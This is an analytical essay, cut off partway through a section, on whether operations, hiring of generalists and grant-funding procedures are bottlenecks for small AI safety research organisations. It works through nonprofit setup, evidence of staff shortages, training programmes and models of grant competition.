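# Operations and administration as a bottleneck in AI safety research

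## What operations work is and who does it in AI safety organisations

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour their makers did not intend. Small organisations funded by grants do much of this research. They must also handle finance, payroll, legal compliance, hiring, contracts, offices, events and programme management, which together are called operations. People in the field disagree about whether operations holds the research back, and this is hard to settle because most of the evidence consists of interviews, forum posts and service providers' accounts of themselves.

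For *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Zurek reviewed about three years of posts on hiring and interviewed five senior operations professionals. She divides operations work into "hard ops", specialist functions such as finance and law, and "soft ops", roles such as programme management or talent management. Organisations can usually fill hard ops jobs from outside AI safety, but Zurek and others think a person needs to know the field already to do soft ops.

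The senior posts have titles borrowed from business. *Scaling organisations making AI go well career review*, from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes these roles. A chief operating officer helps to set strategy and then builds the systems for hiring, pay and events needed to carry it out. A chief of staff takes work off an executive's hands, sometimes including their email. Programme managers design and run fellowships, workshops and conferences. Even in a small team, other staff or outside consultants almost always handle payroll and taxes instead of the chief operating officer.

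"Generalist" here means anyone in a non-research role, such as an operator, a programme manager, a chief of staff or a fieldbuilder (someone who recruits, trains and connects people for the field as a whole). The term is awkward because it includes specialists, such as an accountant with twenty years in nonprofit finance. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026) puts the word in inverted commas and defines it as a specialist in something other than research or policy. A commenter on *AI safety is maturing*, a post about hiring, objected more sharply that each of these roles is a specialism, and that organisations which lump them together write poor job descriptions.

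### Where the research happens

Zurek could find no reliable published headcount of the AI safety field for 2026. The closest was a volunteer's count from September 2025, which estimated about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The volunteer found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff from their websites. Readers pointed out both undercounts and overcounts. A researcher at a centre listed with ten people thought eighteen was closer, while an employee of a Cambridge institute listed with 25 guessed that perhaps a quarter of its work belonged in the count. One organisation appears twice. The total is probably accurate to little better than an order of magnitude.

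The sizes of the groups matter more for operations than the total does. Of the 70 technical groups on that list, 39 have five people or fewer. If a group of five assigns one person full-time to administration, that takes a fifth of its staff.

Who does the administration depends on an organisation's legal structure. An independent nonprofit is its own legal entity with its own board, and its founders are responsible for all the administration until they hire someone to do it. Former Google researchers recently founded one such nonprofit, Sampura Research, to study human oversight of AI models. It had raised $6.5 million when NDTV Profit published *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models*.

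A sponsored project has no tax-exempt status of its own and works under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that holds the project's money and is legally responsible for how it is spent. The sponsor keeps the accounts, drafts contracts, deals with tax and charity law and often employs the staff, according to Mondaq's *Fiscal sponsorship and donor advised funds for charitable endeavors*, a lawyers' guide for founders. The project's leaders still choose the work and seek funding.

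In a university group, the university receives the grant and its central offices run payroll, visas, insurance and contracts. The professor who leads the group writes the applications and reports. A funder pays an individual grantee directly, and the grantee does the taxes, finds health insurance and reports to the funder without administrative support, but has much less to administer because there is no staff or board.

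Safety researchers at company laboratories, by contrast, have finance, legal and recruitment departments to support them. In March 2026 the columnist Parmy Olson published a count that Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, had made at her request from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Her column, reprinted in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports that 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI worked full time on safety. The first three companies said the figure was too low but declined to provide another. These researchers hardly figure in the argument about operations, which concerns people without such departments.

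### A first year, step by step

Suppose three researchers decide in January to start an independent nonprofit in California. One is an American citizen, one is a foreign graduate of an American university, and the third lives in Toronto and plans to stay there. A private foundation has told them it would like to give them $600,000.

They begin by setting up a legal entity. They file articles of incorporation with the state, adopt bylaws and appoint a board. This is the easy part, but California does not let a charity's paid staff and their relatives hold more than 49 per cent of the board seats, so the three need outside directors who will read the accounts and attend meetings. They also need an employer identification number, the tax number that banks and government offices will ask for from then on.

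The team then applies for tax-exempt status, which is the step that takes longest. It wants recognition as a public charity, meaning a nonprofit that is exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code and is not a private foundation, because of the $600,000. Many donors hesitate to give, particularly large sums, until they see the official letter confirming this status. Nonprofit Quarterly's *501c3 application for tax exemption submitted IRS* explains that private foundations also have a legal reason for caution, because a grant to an organisation without public charity status can count as a taxable expenditure. A foundation can avoid this by supervising the grant more closely, but some prefer not to.

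The Internal Revenue Service, the US federal tax authority, offers two application forms. In early 2026 it was deciding 80 per cent of applications on the short form (Form 1023-EZ) within 22 days, or within 120 days where a case needed further review. Only organisations that pass an eligibility worksheet can use the short form. One condition is that they expect receipts of no more than $50,000 a year, which an organisation paying three salaries would exceed.

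So the team fills in the full Form 1023. *Form 1023 and Form 1023-EZ FAQs*, from the accounting firm Wegner CPAs, advises applicants to set aside 20 to 50 hours for the form and its attachments. If the team leaves out the fee, the signature or the identification number, the IRS sends the whole package back. The IRS was issuing 80 per cent of its decisions on complete applications within 191 days. At that rate, a team that files on 2 March has a four in five chance of an answer by 9 September. The application may have no reviewer for much of that time. In early 2026 the IRS had reached only the applications submitted by 8 September 2025, so a team that filed a day later had waited more than four months without a reviewer.

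The team can ask the IRS to process its application sooner. The IRS's *Applying for exemption* accepts a pending grant as grounds if losing it would damage the organisation's ability to keep operating. The team might qualify if the foundation will put this in writing. Otherwise, the three can live on savings, find a donor who does not mind waiting for a tax deduction, or start under a fiscal sponsor.

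Meanwhile they open a bank account, which requires the articles, the tax number and a board resolution naming who may sign. To run payroll, the organisation then registers with the state as an employer, withholds income tax and social security contributions from each salary, pays them over on schedule and files a federal return every quarter. Most small teams buy a payroll service, but somebody still has to choose it, give it correct data and notice when it goes wrong.

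The colleague in Toronto cannot simply join the American payroll. The organisation would usually sign a contractor agreement, which should settle who owns the research, and collect a tax form certifying that the contractor is foreign. But a person who works full time for one client under that client's direction may count as an employee under Canadian law, whatever the contract says. For the foreign graduate, most American work visas require a petition from the employer, which has to show that the job is real and that it can pay the wage. An organisation four months old with an unconfirmed grant would find it hard to show either, and the team will probably pay an immigration lawyer.

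The team also needs insurance. California requires cover for workplace injuries from the first employee, landlords usually want liability cover, and outside board members may ask for a policy that protects them personally. If the team asks the public for donations, it must register as a charity in every state where it does so, and many states also ask for an independent audit, as Mondaq notes.

Form 990, the annual return to the IRS, is public. It is due on the fifteenth day of the fifth month after the accounting year ends, which is 15 May for organisations that use the calendar year, according to the IRS's *Topics for tax-exempt organizations ahead of May 15* (2026). The IRS automatically grants an extension to organisations that request one in time. Organisations still waiting for their tax exemption must also file, ticking a box to show that their application is pending. The three researchers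 first face this deadline in their second spring, but they need to keep financial records from their first transaction.

Grant reports come last, and each funder sets its own requirements, usually an account of the work done and a comparison of spending against the budget. Reporting takes an afternoon or two when an organisation has one funder, but with four that use different headings and reporting years, someone has to keep the books so that every expense can be traced to the right grant.

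### Why the researchers end up doing it

These tasks don't need a researcher, but a three-person team has nobody else to do them. An operations professional with twelve years' experience at young nonprofits in other sectors described the pattern in a 2026 forum post. Researchers tend to lead research organisations, but founders need different skills from researchers. So in the first year the person who knows the subject best ends up running the office, not very well, instead of doing research that nobody else could do.

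The post describes four mistakes that founders often make. First, they start without governance, such as a board, basic policies and an agreement on who decides what, until a funder, a new hire or a quarrel forces them to address it. Second, they put off the dull groundwork. As part-time operating officer of a nonprofit fund, the author had to write its data protection and anti-money-laundering policies from scratch, and thinks the fund could not otherwise have legally taken money or hired anyone. Third, they have no regular schedule of meetings and deadlines once there are more than two people, which leaves the founder coordinating everything. Fourth, they recruit for the gap they can see, when the most useful early hire for a researcher-founder is often someone to take over operations.

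The author admits to being newer to AI safety than to operations, gives no examples from inside AI safety organisations, and asks readers for corrections. The list therefore draws on other sectors, which is plausible because an American charity that studies language models files the same forms as one that runs a food bank. But the author also does this kind of work for a living, and doesn't count how many organisations made each mistake. The post's starting point, that the field undervalues founders and operators, is no better supported. *AI safety undervalues founders* is by its own description a set of hot takes with thin substantiation, and it discloses its writer's conflict of interest as the founder of a safety organisation.

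The experience of Formation Research, a young group in London, partly fits the list. In *I started an AI safety research org and think these 7 things*, its founder describes how informal advisers agreed to meet for an hour each quarter and how some later became legal trustees. That remedy for the first mistake takes little time. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, and Impact Ops, which sells operational help, handled much of the legal and administrative work, and the founder estimates that the rest takes about 5 per cent of working time. However, the group had not yet recruited its founding team, so it had had little chance to make the mistakes about coordination and hiring order.

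### When a burden is a bottleneck

Operations work could take up a good part of the three researchers' week without being the bottleneck in their research. A bottleneck is the input for which one more unit would raise output most, given the current amounts of the others.

Suppose the team has 480 working hours a month and spends a quarter of them, 120 hours, on administration, which leaves 360 for research. Each study takes 120 hours of research and $10,000 of computing. With a computing budget of $20,000 a month, the team has time for three studies but can finish only two, so computing is the bottleneck. If a donor offers another $10,000 a month and the team spends it on computing, it can finish three. If it instead hires an administrator who takes over all 120 hours, it has time for four studies but still finishes two.

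If the computing budget were $40,000 and nothing else changed, the answer would reverse. Working hours would limit the team to three studies, so more computing would add nothing, while the administrator would add a fourth study. A survey finding that researchers spend a quarter of their time on paperwork therefore cannot show that operations is the constraint unless we also know what else they are short of.

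Some operations tasks take few hours but hold everything up. The full exemption form takes one person perhaps a week, but the wait for a reply can delay access to a foundation's money for half a year. Similarly, Zurek says that an organisation that cannot find a head of operations may be unable to take on several more researchers, even if it has the money and the candidates.

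## The case that experienced operators are the scarcest input

Some people who run AI safety programmes think that many organisations have the money and the research candidates but nobody to run them. Kairos and Constellation put this view most strongly in April 2026. Both are fieldbuilding organisations; Kairos supports university groups, and Constellation runs a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area. They wrote that the field has more good technical and policy ideas than people who can carry them out, that extra researchers outside the top tenth now add less than they once did, and that generalists are the "binding constraint". They were announcing a training programme for generalists at the time, which gave them a reason to describe the shortage as severe.

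### A shortage that comes and goes

The claim first spread in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and supplied much of AI safety's early money and staff. Todd and Duda argued in *Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism* (2018) that operations management was among the highest-impact roles in the movement and in work on existential risk.

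80,000 Hours' *Operations management in high-impact organisations* originally based this claim largely on a 2017 survey, whose results still appear in the revised version. When leaders named the skills their own organisations needed most, generalist research scored 20, management 15, operations 10, and administration and office management another 10. Operations therefore ranked high, but below research.

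The same leaders estimated what a recent hire was worth to them in donations over three years. The median was $1 million for a senior hire and $250,000 for a junior one. Because the survey had not separated operators from other staff, 80,000 Hours went back to two people who managed operations staff. One of them valued a good junior operator at $300,000 and a senior one at $5 million. These are guesses by people whose job was to hire operators, and 80,000 Hours warns that they are very rough.

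The shortage then eased. By the start of 2022, the article carried a note saying that more people in the movement now wanted these jobs, that employers were finding it easier to hire outsiders, and that several recent hiring rounds had gone well. *Some Scattered Thoughts on Operations*, posted in January 2021 by someone with a year's experience in such a job, also reports successful outside hires and adds that the movement had only a few openings a year. Unlike the note, it describes the movement's own members as generally uninterested in these jobs or unqualified for them.

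In January 2022 an anonymous policy professional asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether the note was wrong. Someone who worked on hiring at Open Philanthropy, the large funder now called Coefficient Giving, replied that they could easily think of more than ten organisations struggling to find skilled operators. But a person who had hired for two fully remote organisations had never noticed a shortage. Their hiring rounds had produced two or three highly skilled candidates in 2018 and now produced about ten. They suspected that other organisations were struggling because they wanted people to live in San Francisco or London on a nonprofit salary. A reply from 80,000 Hours suggested that the shortage had eased by early 2020 and then worsened.

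Complaints about a shortage of experienced operators seem to follow increases in funding. Todd and Duda wrote after a sudden rise in funding, the alarm of 2022 came with another, and the present one comes as donors prepare to give much more. This pattern makes sense because money can arrive in a month, while a management team takes years to build. Employers seem to have ended the earlier shortage around 2020, partly by hiring outsiders, which suggests that they can end this one too.

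### The numbers behind the 2026 argument

In 2025 a graduate of Non-Trivial, a selective fellowship for pre-university students, tried to work out why the next step into AI safety was so hard. In about 30 hours of research and conversations, the student found more than twenty full-time training fellowships. Only three were for people who did not want to be researchers, and each of those accepted at most 2 per cent of applicants.

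The student argues that this affects who leads the field. Fellowships select for research ability, and the people who get in are the ones who stay. Some of them later run organisations or do advocacy, which may be only their second-best skill. Someone who just misses a research place, but might have been outstanding at running an organisation, concludes that the field has no use for them. The student has medium to low confidence in this argument, which rests on conversations rather than data about people's later careers.

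Kairos and Constellation expected about 20 research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, while seven programmes for non-researchers would train about 300. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* repeats their comparison and credits them, so the two sources provide only one estimate. The research figure is partly extrapolated from data that ends in late 2024.

The 300 are a mixed group. The seven programmes train journalists, founders, policy staff, communicators and organisers of university groups, and none is meant to produce a head of operations. Kairos and Constellation think the field's existing programmes lead to only five to ten fieldbuilding generalists being hired each year.

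The ratio may not show a shortage. The two organisations also estimate that a few hundred people do non-research work in AI safety and a few thousand do research. By those estimates, the field trains operators and researchers in roughly the same proportion as it already employs them. Whether that is too few operators depends on how many a given number of researchers needs, which nobody seems to have measured.

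Vacancies are a better guide to demand. One job-seeker with an operations background searched four job boards for five weeks in late summer 2025 and found 25 generalist posts in AI safety that matched his skills. At that pace there would be about 250 such posts a year. If only five to ten people a year come through the training programmes, employers must fill nearly all of these posts some other way or leave them empty.

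Kairos and Constellation wrote that a research post often attracts dozens of qualified people, while a non-research post may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom only zero to five meet the core requirements. They based this on their own hiring, two years of running training programmes, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders over six months. They didn't name the organisations because they hadn't asked permission, so outsiders can't check the figures.

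Other sources offer some support for this view. According to 80,000 Hours, a policy fellowship at IAPS, an AI policy think tank, drew thousands of applications, but only a few qualified people applied for the job of helping to run it. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* cites two surveys, one of its own and one by a grantmaker, in which organisations had most trouble filling senior management and operations posts. The surveys are better evidence than the anecdotes, but they too record only what employers find difficult.

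Leaders in the field may be worsening the shortage of experienced operators through the advice they give applicants. When 80,000 Hours asked 38 people who run organisations in the field how applicants could build their skills, for its *Survey results* (2025), they most often recommended BlueDot's courses, the Talos Fellowship in European policy, the research programme MATS, and fellowships at three other research centres and programmes. None of these exists mainly to train operators. Yet *What 3 654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, an analysis of three years of advertisements, found that employers filling leadership posts usually ask for management combined with operations, strategy or policy, and seldom for research or technical skill.

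The count of zero to five depends heavily on what employers require. Kairos and Constellation's core requirements are general competence, strong commitment to the mission and meaningful knowledge of AI safety, by which they mean more than an introductory course provides. In a hypothetical pool of 300 applicants, 30 have run operations well at another nonprofit and 12 know the field, with three people in both groups. An employer who requires both would have three candidates, but could raise that to 30 by being willing to teach the field.

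A role that is hard to fill isn't necessarily a bottleneck, since it can still add little once filled. Kairos and Constellation avoided any strong claim that generalists have more impact than researchers, but anyone who calls generalists the binding constraint is making that claim.

Salaries also give some reason to doubt the claim. If operators were the scarcest input, employers would probably outbid each other for them, but 80,000 Hours reports that the median technical job pays more than the median fieldbuilding job. People who believe in the shortage can reply that the field undervalues operators, which is part of their complaint, and that AI companies push up technical salaries. University centres may also be unable to raise their offers, because the university sets the pay scale. But if an independent nonprofit has searched for a year without raising its offer, its failure to hire doesn't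 show that no suitable candidate exists.

### How one vacancy stops several hires

The best argument for the view starts from the fact that every new researcher creates work for somebody else, and it does not depend on counting applicants.

Suppose a research group of twelve has no head of operations (the figures here are invented). Its director can spare 500 hours a year for administration. Keeping the current staff paid, insured and under contract takes 25 hours per person, or 300 in total, which leaves 200. Each new researcher takes 80 hours to recruit and settle in, plus the same 25 hours, for a total of 105. The director can therefore add only one researcher this year, even though a grant covers six new salaries and good people have applied.

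Suppose the group instead spends one of those six salaries on a head of operations, who adds perhaps 1,600 hours. Five new researchers need 525 of those hours, so the group ends the year with five new researchers instead of one.

The result depends on the unspent money. If the grant had covered only one salary, the head of operations would have taken the researcher's place and the group would have gained nobody. A second head of operations would add nothing, because the first still has spare time. So the mechanism works best in organisations that already have money to grow, which are also the ones most likely to complain that operators are scarce.

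In practice the director needs help with decisions as well as more time. A junior assistant can run payroll, but somebody has to set the salary policy, choose who will manage new staff and decide what to do when one of them is failing. 80,000 Hours notes that small teams can get by with few systems, but that this stops working somewhere between five and thirty people. In February 2026, in the discussion under *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, was asked why strong candidates still could not find work in a field that claims to need them. Part of his answer was that organisations may not have the management capacity to absorb more staff.

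Surveys of vacancies can miss a shortage of leaders. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek points out that when an organisation can't find a leader, a researcher may step in out of duty. The organisation then has no open post to count, but it has lost some of the researcher's time. Zurek had heard of a few organisations that had searched for a leader for a long time, but found no systematic data.

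A separate argument for fieldbuilders is that one of them can bring many other people into the field. 80,000 Hours gives the example of BlueDot, whose team of seven has reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full-time in AI safety. If the courses made each of those 1,000 people 10 per cent more likely to enter the field, BlueDot has produced the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10 per cent is an assumption, and the 1,000 is hard to reconcile with the same review's estimate that the whole field had just over a thousand full-time workers in 2025. 80,000 Hours is itself a fieldbuilding organisation.

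### What employers told two job-seekers

In 2026, two people trying to enter AI safety as generalists made the fullest attempt to ask employers about this. One had built up operations at architecture and IT consultancies and had done the vacancy count above. The other had led data and analytics work. They approached about 20 organisations, and twelve replied. When they published, they had completed seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and received one written response. They left out five more interviews that were still under way.

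Most interviewees ran operations, finance or hiring at fieldbuilding and governance organisations. Few came from technical research groups, whose output is at issue. The interviewers asked how each organisation found candidates, how it judged them, which posts were hardest to fill and whether the whole field had a shortage. They sorted the answers into themes with some help from AI, then checked every theme by hand.

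They were open about their bias. Both were paying for their own career change and had run into the barrier they were studying, and they had started with the idea of founding a fellowship for people like themselves. They call the findings directional.

The clearest finding is that people get these jobs through people they know. Four participants said they hired most often through personal connections, and all but one of the others implied it. Open hiring rounds had brought in either few applicants or applicants who did not know the field. The low numbers don't quite match the hundreds of applications that Kairos and Constellation describe. The number of applicants may depend on how well known the employer is, but there were too few interviews to tell.

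Participants gave several reasons why open hiring rounds fail. Language models have made applications so easy to write that a good one no longer shows interest or clear thinking. Managers who have spent their careers inside the field struggle to judge experience in government or consulting. Effective altruism fellowships used to reassure them that an unfamiliar applicant was serious, but that signal is weakening as AI safety becomes more separate from the movement, and nothing has replaced it.

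Participants thought that motivated juniors were plentiful but that the field lacked people with years of experience elsewhere, who know how businesses and government departments work. One said that colleagues in AI safety were much younger on average than in any other sector they had worked in. Another described operations staff who had no background in operations and made decisions as a researcher would, and whose work others then had to correct. The participant who had done the most hiring thought the best sign in a candidate was previous work at a nonprofit, because people with that experience already know about compliance duties and funding cycles.

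One participant said, unprompted, that many organisations have few written procedures, and several others described the effects of this problem. The participant who raised it had joined a six-year-old organisation that kept no record of how it had made its decisions, and had to trace its history through a chain of former staff. Hiring an excellent operator will do such an organisation little lasting good if the operator's knowledge is lost when they leave.

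Employers also disagree about what they want. Some put commitment to the mission first and expect to teach the rest. Others put professional skill first, since anyone willing to apply at these salaries has already shown some commitment. The same candidate could therefore pass one employer's screening and fail another's. Most employers rely on work tests, in which applicants try a sample of the job, but the interviewers found early signs that some tests measure the wrong skills.

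### Whether an operator has to know the field

Everyone in this debate accepts that accountants and lawyers can come from outside the field. They disagree about soft ops and about senior posts that combine administration with strategy.

80,000 Hours makes the fullest case for hiring operators who know the field. A senior operator has to stand in for the director, who may hold unusual beliefs. Leaders who think AI could cause human extinction within ten years will make different choices about hiring, budgets and risk than an ordinary charity would. An excellent operator from a hospital or museum might sensibly build up reserves and sign a long lease when the leaders want to spend the money in three years. Busy staff are reluctant to take the time to teach new hires to see this. One expert would accept a candidate with several fewer years of management experience if that person could be trusted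 to make such decisions. The older review adds that staff with little interest in effective altruism are much more likely to leave, though 80,000 Hours bases this on its own observation and gives no figures.

Several participants in the 2026 interviews thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist posts in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years to develop. They gave a single example of their own choosing, in which an organisation hired someone with no experience of AI safety to manage its relations with other institutions. That person picked up the background in weeks and made the organisation much more efficient.

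A commenter on the interviews doubted that anyone could learn so fast without a great deal of individual mentoring, which he thought nobody was providing, and suspected that people who claimed otherwise had low standards. He argued that people in AI safety hold very different views of the problem, and that a newcomer can summarise these views in a few points and wrongly believe they understand them. In his view, an employer who hires an outsider must either limit how far that person can rise or risk promoting somebody who doesn't understand the strategy. He acknowledged that he had managed only a very small team.

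The Non-Trivial graduate's essay had set off a similar argument in 2025. The graduate imagined two candidates for a senior management job: a researcher who had become a research manager, and a technology company manager with a business degree who had come to AI safety in mid-career. A commenter with long experience of hiring said they would choose the researcher, because they had trained researchers to be adequate managers but could not give the other candidate enough technical understanding to set priorities. The graduate conceded the point. This argument is persuasive for jobs that involve deciding which experiments to run, but much less so for running a conference or the hiring process. The interview participants also split over research managers in particular.

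How much commitment matters may also depend on an organisation's size. *Some Scattered Thoughts on Operations* compares the first employee of a three-person start-up, who needs to believe in the product, with one more employee at Goldman Sachs, for whom belief matters less. It cites successful hires of outsiders as a reason to doubt that commitment matters so much. But even outsiders with standard skills can be hard to find. 80,000 Hours had seen several organisations struggle to hire a good bookkeeper, and candidates' ignorance of AI safety can hardly explain that.

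Part of the disagreement is about where employers have looked. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek wrote that almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders exist outside the AI safety community. A commenter found this astounding and pointed to the Sierra Club, an American environmental group with about 4 million members and chapters in every state, and to the labour, religious and voter registration movements. Zurek replied that such people exist but employers have no obvious place to find them. That is a weaker claim, and a good recruiter could help find them. The organiser of a career bootcamp was surprised to read in the interview findings that senior generalists were scarce, because many were attending the bootcamp and wanted to work in AI safety.

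The two sides also tend to confuse knowledge and commitment. A newcomer who cares a great deal about the problem may not know the vocabulary, and the interviewers suspected that hiring managers take this for a lack of commitment. Commitment is harder to judge than knowledge, which can be tested and taught, and someone who has learned the vocabulary can fake commitment.

A fairly cheap test would do much to settle whether experienced operators from outside the field can learn what they need within weeks. Several organisations would give the same exercise to experienced operators from other nonprofits and to less experienced people from inside the field. It would cover decisions that are supposed to need inside knowledge, such as setting a budget under uncertainty about how soon powerful AI will arrive, or drawing up a shortlist for a fellowship. The outsiders would do a comparable exercise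 after six weeks in the job, and directors would mark all the answers without knowing who wrote them. If the outsiders caught up, employers could drop the requirement for inside knowledge and choose from a much larger pool. If they were still well behind, the sceptics would be right that weeks are not enough, and employers would have better reason to keep the requirement.

The exercise would miss some things, such as whether the outsiders stay. To measure those, employers would need to follow both groups for a year or two and record how often the director had to reverse a decision, how much of the director's time each person took, and who left. Neither side appears to have tried any of this.

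### Programmes for generalists

The oldest remedy is to promote from within. Malo Bourgon joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first AI safety organisations, in an operations job and is now its chief executive. 80,000 Hours reports that many organisations now train junior staff for senior posts because they can't find experienced people who share their outlook. A commenter who runs educational programmes described starting even earlier, by watching which volunteers got things done and then hiring them. People developed this way know the organisation well, but the approach can't supply someone who has already taken a nonprofit from 30 staff to 100.

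Groups such as Successif and High Impact Professionals offer advice and short courses for experienced people. 80,000 Hours also recommends part-time consulting, which lets an employer see somebody's work before offering a permanent job. Several hiring managers described this option as low-risk and underused. Consulting would also give an outsider some of the inside knowledge employers want.

The Astra Fellowship mostly trains researchers but has had a few places for fieldbuilders, one of which Zurek held. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, she credits it with bringing her to the Bay Area, giving her a mentor and contacts, and paying for six months of full-time development. She can't imagine becoming a fieldbuilder from outside without something similar, though she was not a complete outsider, having already organised effective altruism groups. A forum reader has since asked whether Astra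 is leaving the track out of its current cycle. Kairos's own Pathfinder Fellowship, for organisers of university groups, has had less success in producing fieldbuilders, because most of its fellows still plan to become researchers.

Kairos and Constellation announced the Generator Residency in April 2026. It offered 15 to 30 people three months at Constellation's office, from 15 June to 28 August. Residents spent the first weeks writing project proposals and meeting people in the field, then carried out a project with a budget and with advice from generalists at established organisations. Suggested projects included running a specialist conference, setting up a travel grants scheme, and building hiring systems for two or three small safety organisations. Some residents could continue for another three months.

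The residency's design addresses one of the complaints well. Employers won't trust untested juniors with important work, because bad operations can damage an organisation in a way that a bad research project usually doesn't. As a result, juniors never get tested. A finished project gives them something to show employers. But the residency is aimed mainly at ambitious juniors, and the employers in the 2026 interviews said they already had enough of them. Three months of running projects will not turn a recent graduate into a head of operations who enables a group to hire five researchers, though it might be a first step towards that role.

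The organisers hope that most residents who want jobs will have full-time roles at impactful organisations within twelve months of the programme's end, that is, by August 2027. They do not seem to have published placement figures as of early October 2026. When they do, the useful comparison will be with applicants who narrowly missed a place, because people capable enough to be accepted might well have found jobs without the programme.

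## The case that funding procedures create the burden

Hiring more operations staff would spare researchers some paperwork but wouldn't reduce the total. Some people attribute much of this paperwork to how funders give money. Funders ask small organisations to reapply every year or two, take months to decide, tie money to particular projects, require reports, and have to check whom they can legally pay. If this is the main cause, a few large funders could reduce the burden for everyone by changing their rules.

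The best evidence comes from universities, where several studies have measured how long grant applications take. The evidence from AI safety consists mainly of funders' instructions to applicants, a digest of funders, and forum arguments between applicants and grantmakers, the people who assess applications and decide or recommend grants.

### The hours behind one grant

Suppose an application takes 40 hours and one in ten succeeds (both numbers are illustrative). Applicants then spend 400 hours, or ten working weeks, for every grant awarded, and 360 of those hours go into rejected applications.

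In *If You Can't Measure It, You Can't Manage It*, a scientist who tracked the time found that each proposal took 80 to 100 hours and that reusing an old one saved hardly any time. Since agencies rarely fund more than a tenth of proposals, the scientist estimated that winning one new grant a year would mean writing ten, which would take 800 to 1,000 hours, or about half a working year.

*To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) surveyed 113 astronomers and 82 psychologists in the United States about their applications for federal funding between 2009 and 2012. The average proposal took the lead researcher 116 hours and the co-investigators another 55. Proposals that took longer to write were no more likely to win, although people who submitted more proposals won more money.

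Herbert and colleagues found an even higher figure in 2013, when they surveyed Australian researchers who had applied to the National Health and Medical Research Council. *Can't We Do Better?*, a later cost-benefit analysis of proposal writing, summarizes their results as an average of 38 days for a new proposal and 28 for a resubmitted one. These are applicants' own estimates, and people who resent a task may overestimate how long it took.

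Some of this time isn't administrative. *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* (2026) reports how applicants said they divided their time. They spent 30 per cent on the main scientific argument, 14 per cent on background reading and early data analysis, and 14 per cent on research design. The budget and its internal approvals took 9 per cent, documents such as resource justifications and data management plans took another 9, and letters of support took 4. An administrator could therefore take over perhaps a fifth of the work, so if applications are the main burden on researchers, hiring operations staff will relieve only a small part of it.

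### Why a shorter form may not help

Gross and Bergstrom (2019) argue in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* that the competition itself causes most of the waste. In their model, each researcher has a project of scientific value v. The funder can't observe v, only the strength x of the proposal, and funds the proposals that reviewers rank highest.

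A stronger proposal costs more time, c(v, x), though a good idea is easier to write up well than a poor one. Writing also sharpens the idea, so the researcher recovers a fraction k of that cost. Winning may bring a private reward too, such as promotion, worth v₀. If η(x) is the chance that a proposal of strength x wins, the researcher chooses the x that maximises

(v₀ + v) η(x) − (1 − k) c(v, x).

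In a simplified example, ten researchers have projects worth 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 days of scientific progress. Reviewers rank proposals perfectly, and every researcher needs the same time to write a proposal of a given strength. The example leaves out private rewards and the benefits of writing.

With five awards, the researcher whose project is worth 50 days would spend up to 50 days to win one. The five people with better projects must therefore each spend just over 50 days writing a proposal too strong for that researcher to match. Their projects are worth 400 days in total and the writing takes about 250 days, so the net gain to science is 150 days, or 30 per grant.

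With a single award, the researcher whose project is worth 90 days would spend up to 90 days applying. The researcher whose project is worth 100 has to spend slightly more than that to win, so science gains only about 10 days. Gross and Bergstrom prove more generally that if reviewers judge perfectly and the funder can support only one of many projects, the effort wasted on winning approaches the value of the project.

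Private rewards make things worse. If winning also brings a promotion that each researcher values at 20 days, the runner-up will spend up to 110 days, and the winner has to match that. The promotion still leaves the winner ahead, but science loses 10 days.

Gross and Bergstrom therefore suggest a partial lottery, in which reviewers reject weak proposals and the funder draws lots among the rest. Suppose the funder has one award and lets five proposals into the draw. A place in the draw is worth a fifth of an award, so the researcher with the 50-day project would spend at most 10 days to get in. The five researchers with better projects can therefore secure their places by spending about 10 days each. Their projects are worth 80 days on average, so after subtracting the 50 days spent on proposals, science gains 30 days, three times as much as in the contest for a single award. But the best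 project has only a one in five chance of being funded.

Gross and Bergstrom did not base their numerical examples on data, and they left out the funder's own costs and the time applicants save by reusing a proposal elsewhere. They also found that imperfect reviewers reduce the waste, because there is less point in polishing a strong proposal if reviewers can't tell it from another strong one.

Their prediction about forms has some support. The Australian council halved the length of its application in 2014, and researchers then spent more time on their proposals. Two divisions of the US National Science Foundation introduced a short first stage in 2012. It did not reduce applicants' total workload by much, and the divisions later dropped it. Gross and Bergstrom call these cases anecdotes, and other things may have changed in the same years.

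A smaller Australian scheme had more success. *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* describes four rounds in 2012 and 2013 in which applicants spent an average of about seven days on a proposal and heard back in six to eight weeks. But the total applicant time per grant still depended on how many people applied. In the second round, 89 eligible proposals competed for five grants. If each took the average time, applicants spent about 128 days per grant. In the last round, 31 competed for five, and the total fell to about 48 days per grant. The grants were small, typically AU$60,000 to AU$75,000, which may be why at least half the applicants in each round spent five days or less. A few spent a month or more.

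Evidence on lotteries is still limited. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (2025) found that a German lottery scheme was associated with lower estimated costs, but this doesn't prove that the lottery reduced them. New Zealand's Health Research Council introduced a partial lottery in 2013, but most large public agencies that have considered one have not adopted it. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) notes concerns that lotteries could weaken public trust and frustrate researchers who want funders to reward merit.

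### What AI safety funders ask for

Application forms in AI safety are much shorter than those in medicine or astronomy. In early 2025, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for technical research asked for a first statement of 300 words. Coefficient expected to answer within two weeks and to decide about two months after receiving a full proposal. Discrete projects would typically last six months to two years.

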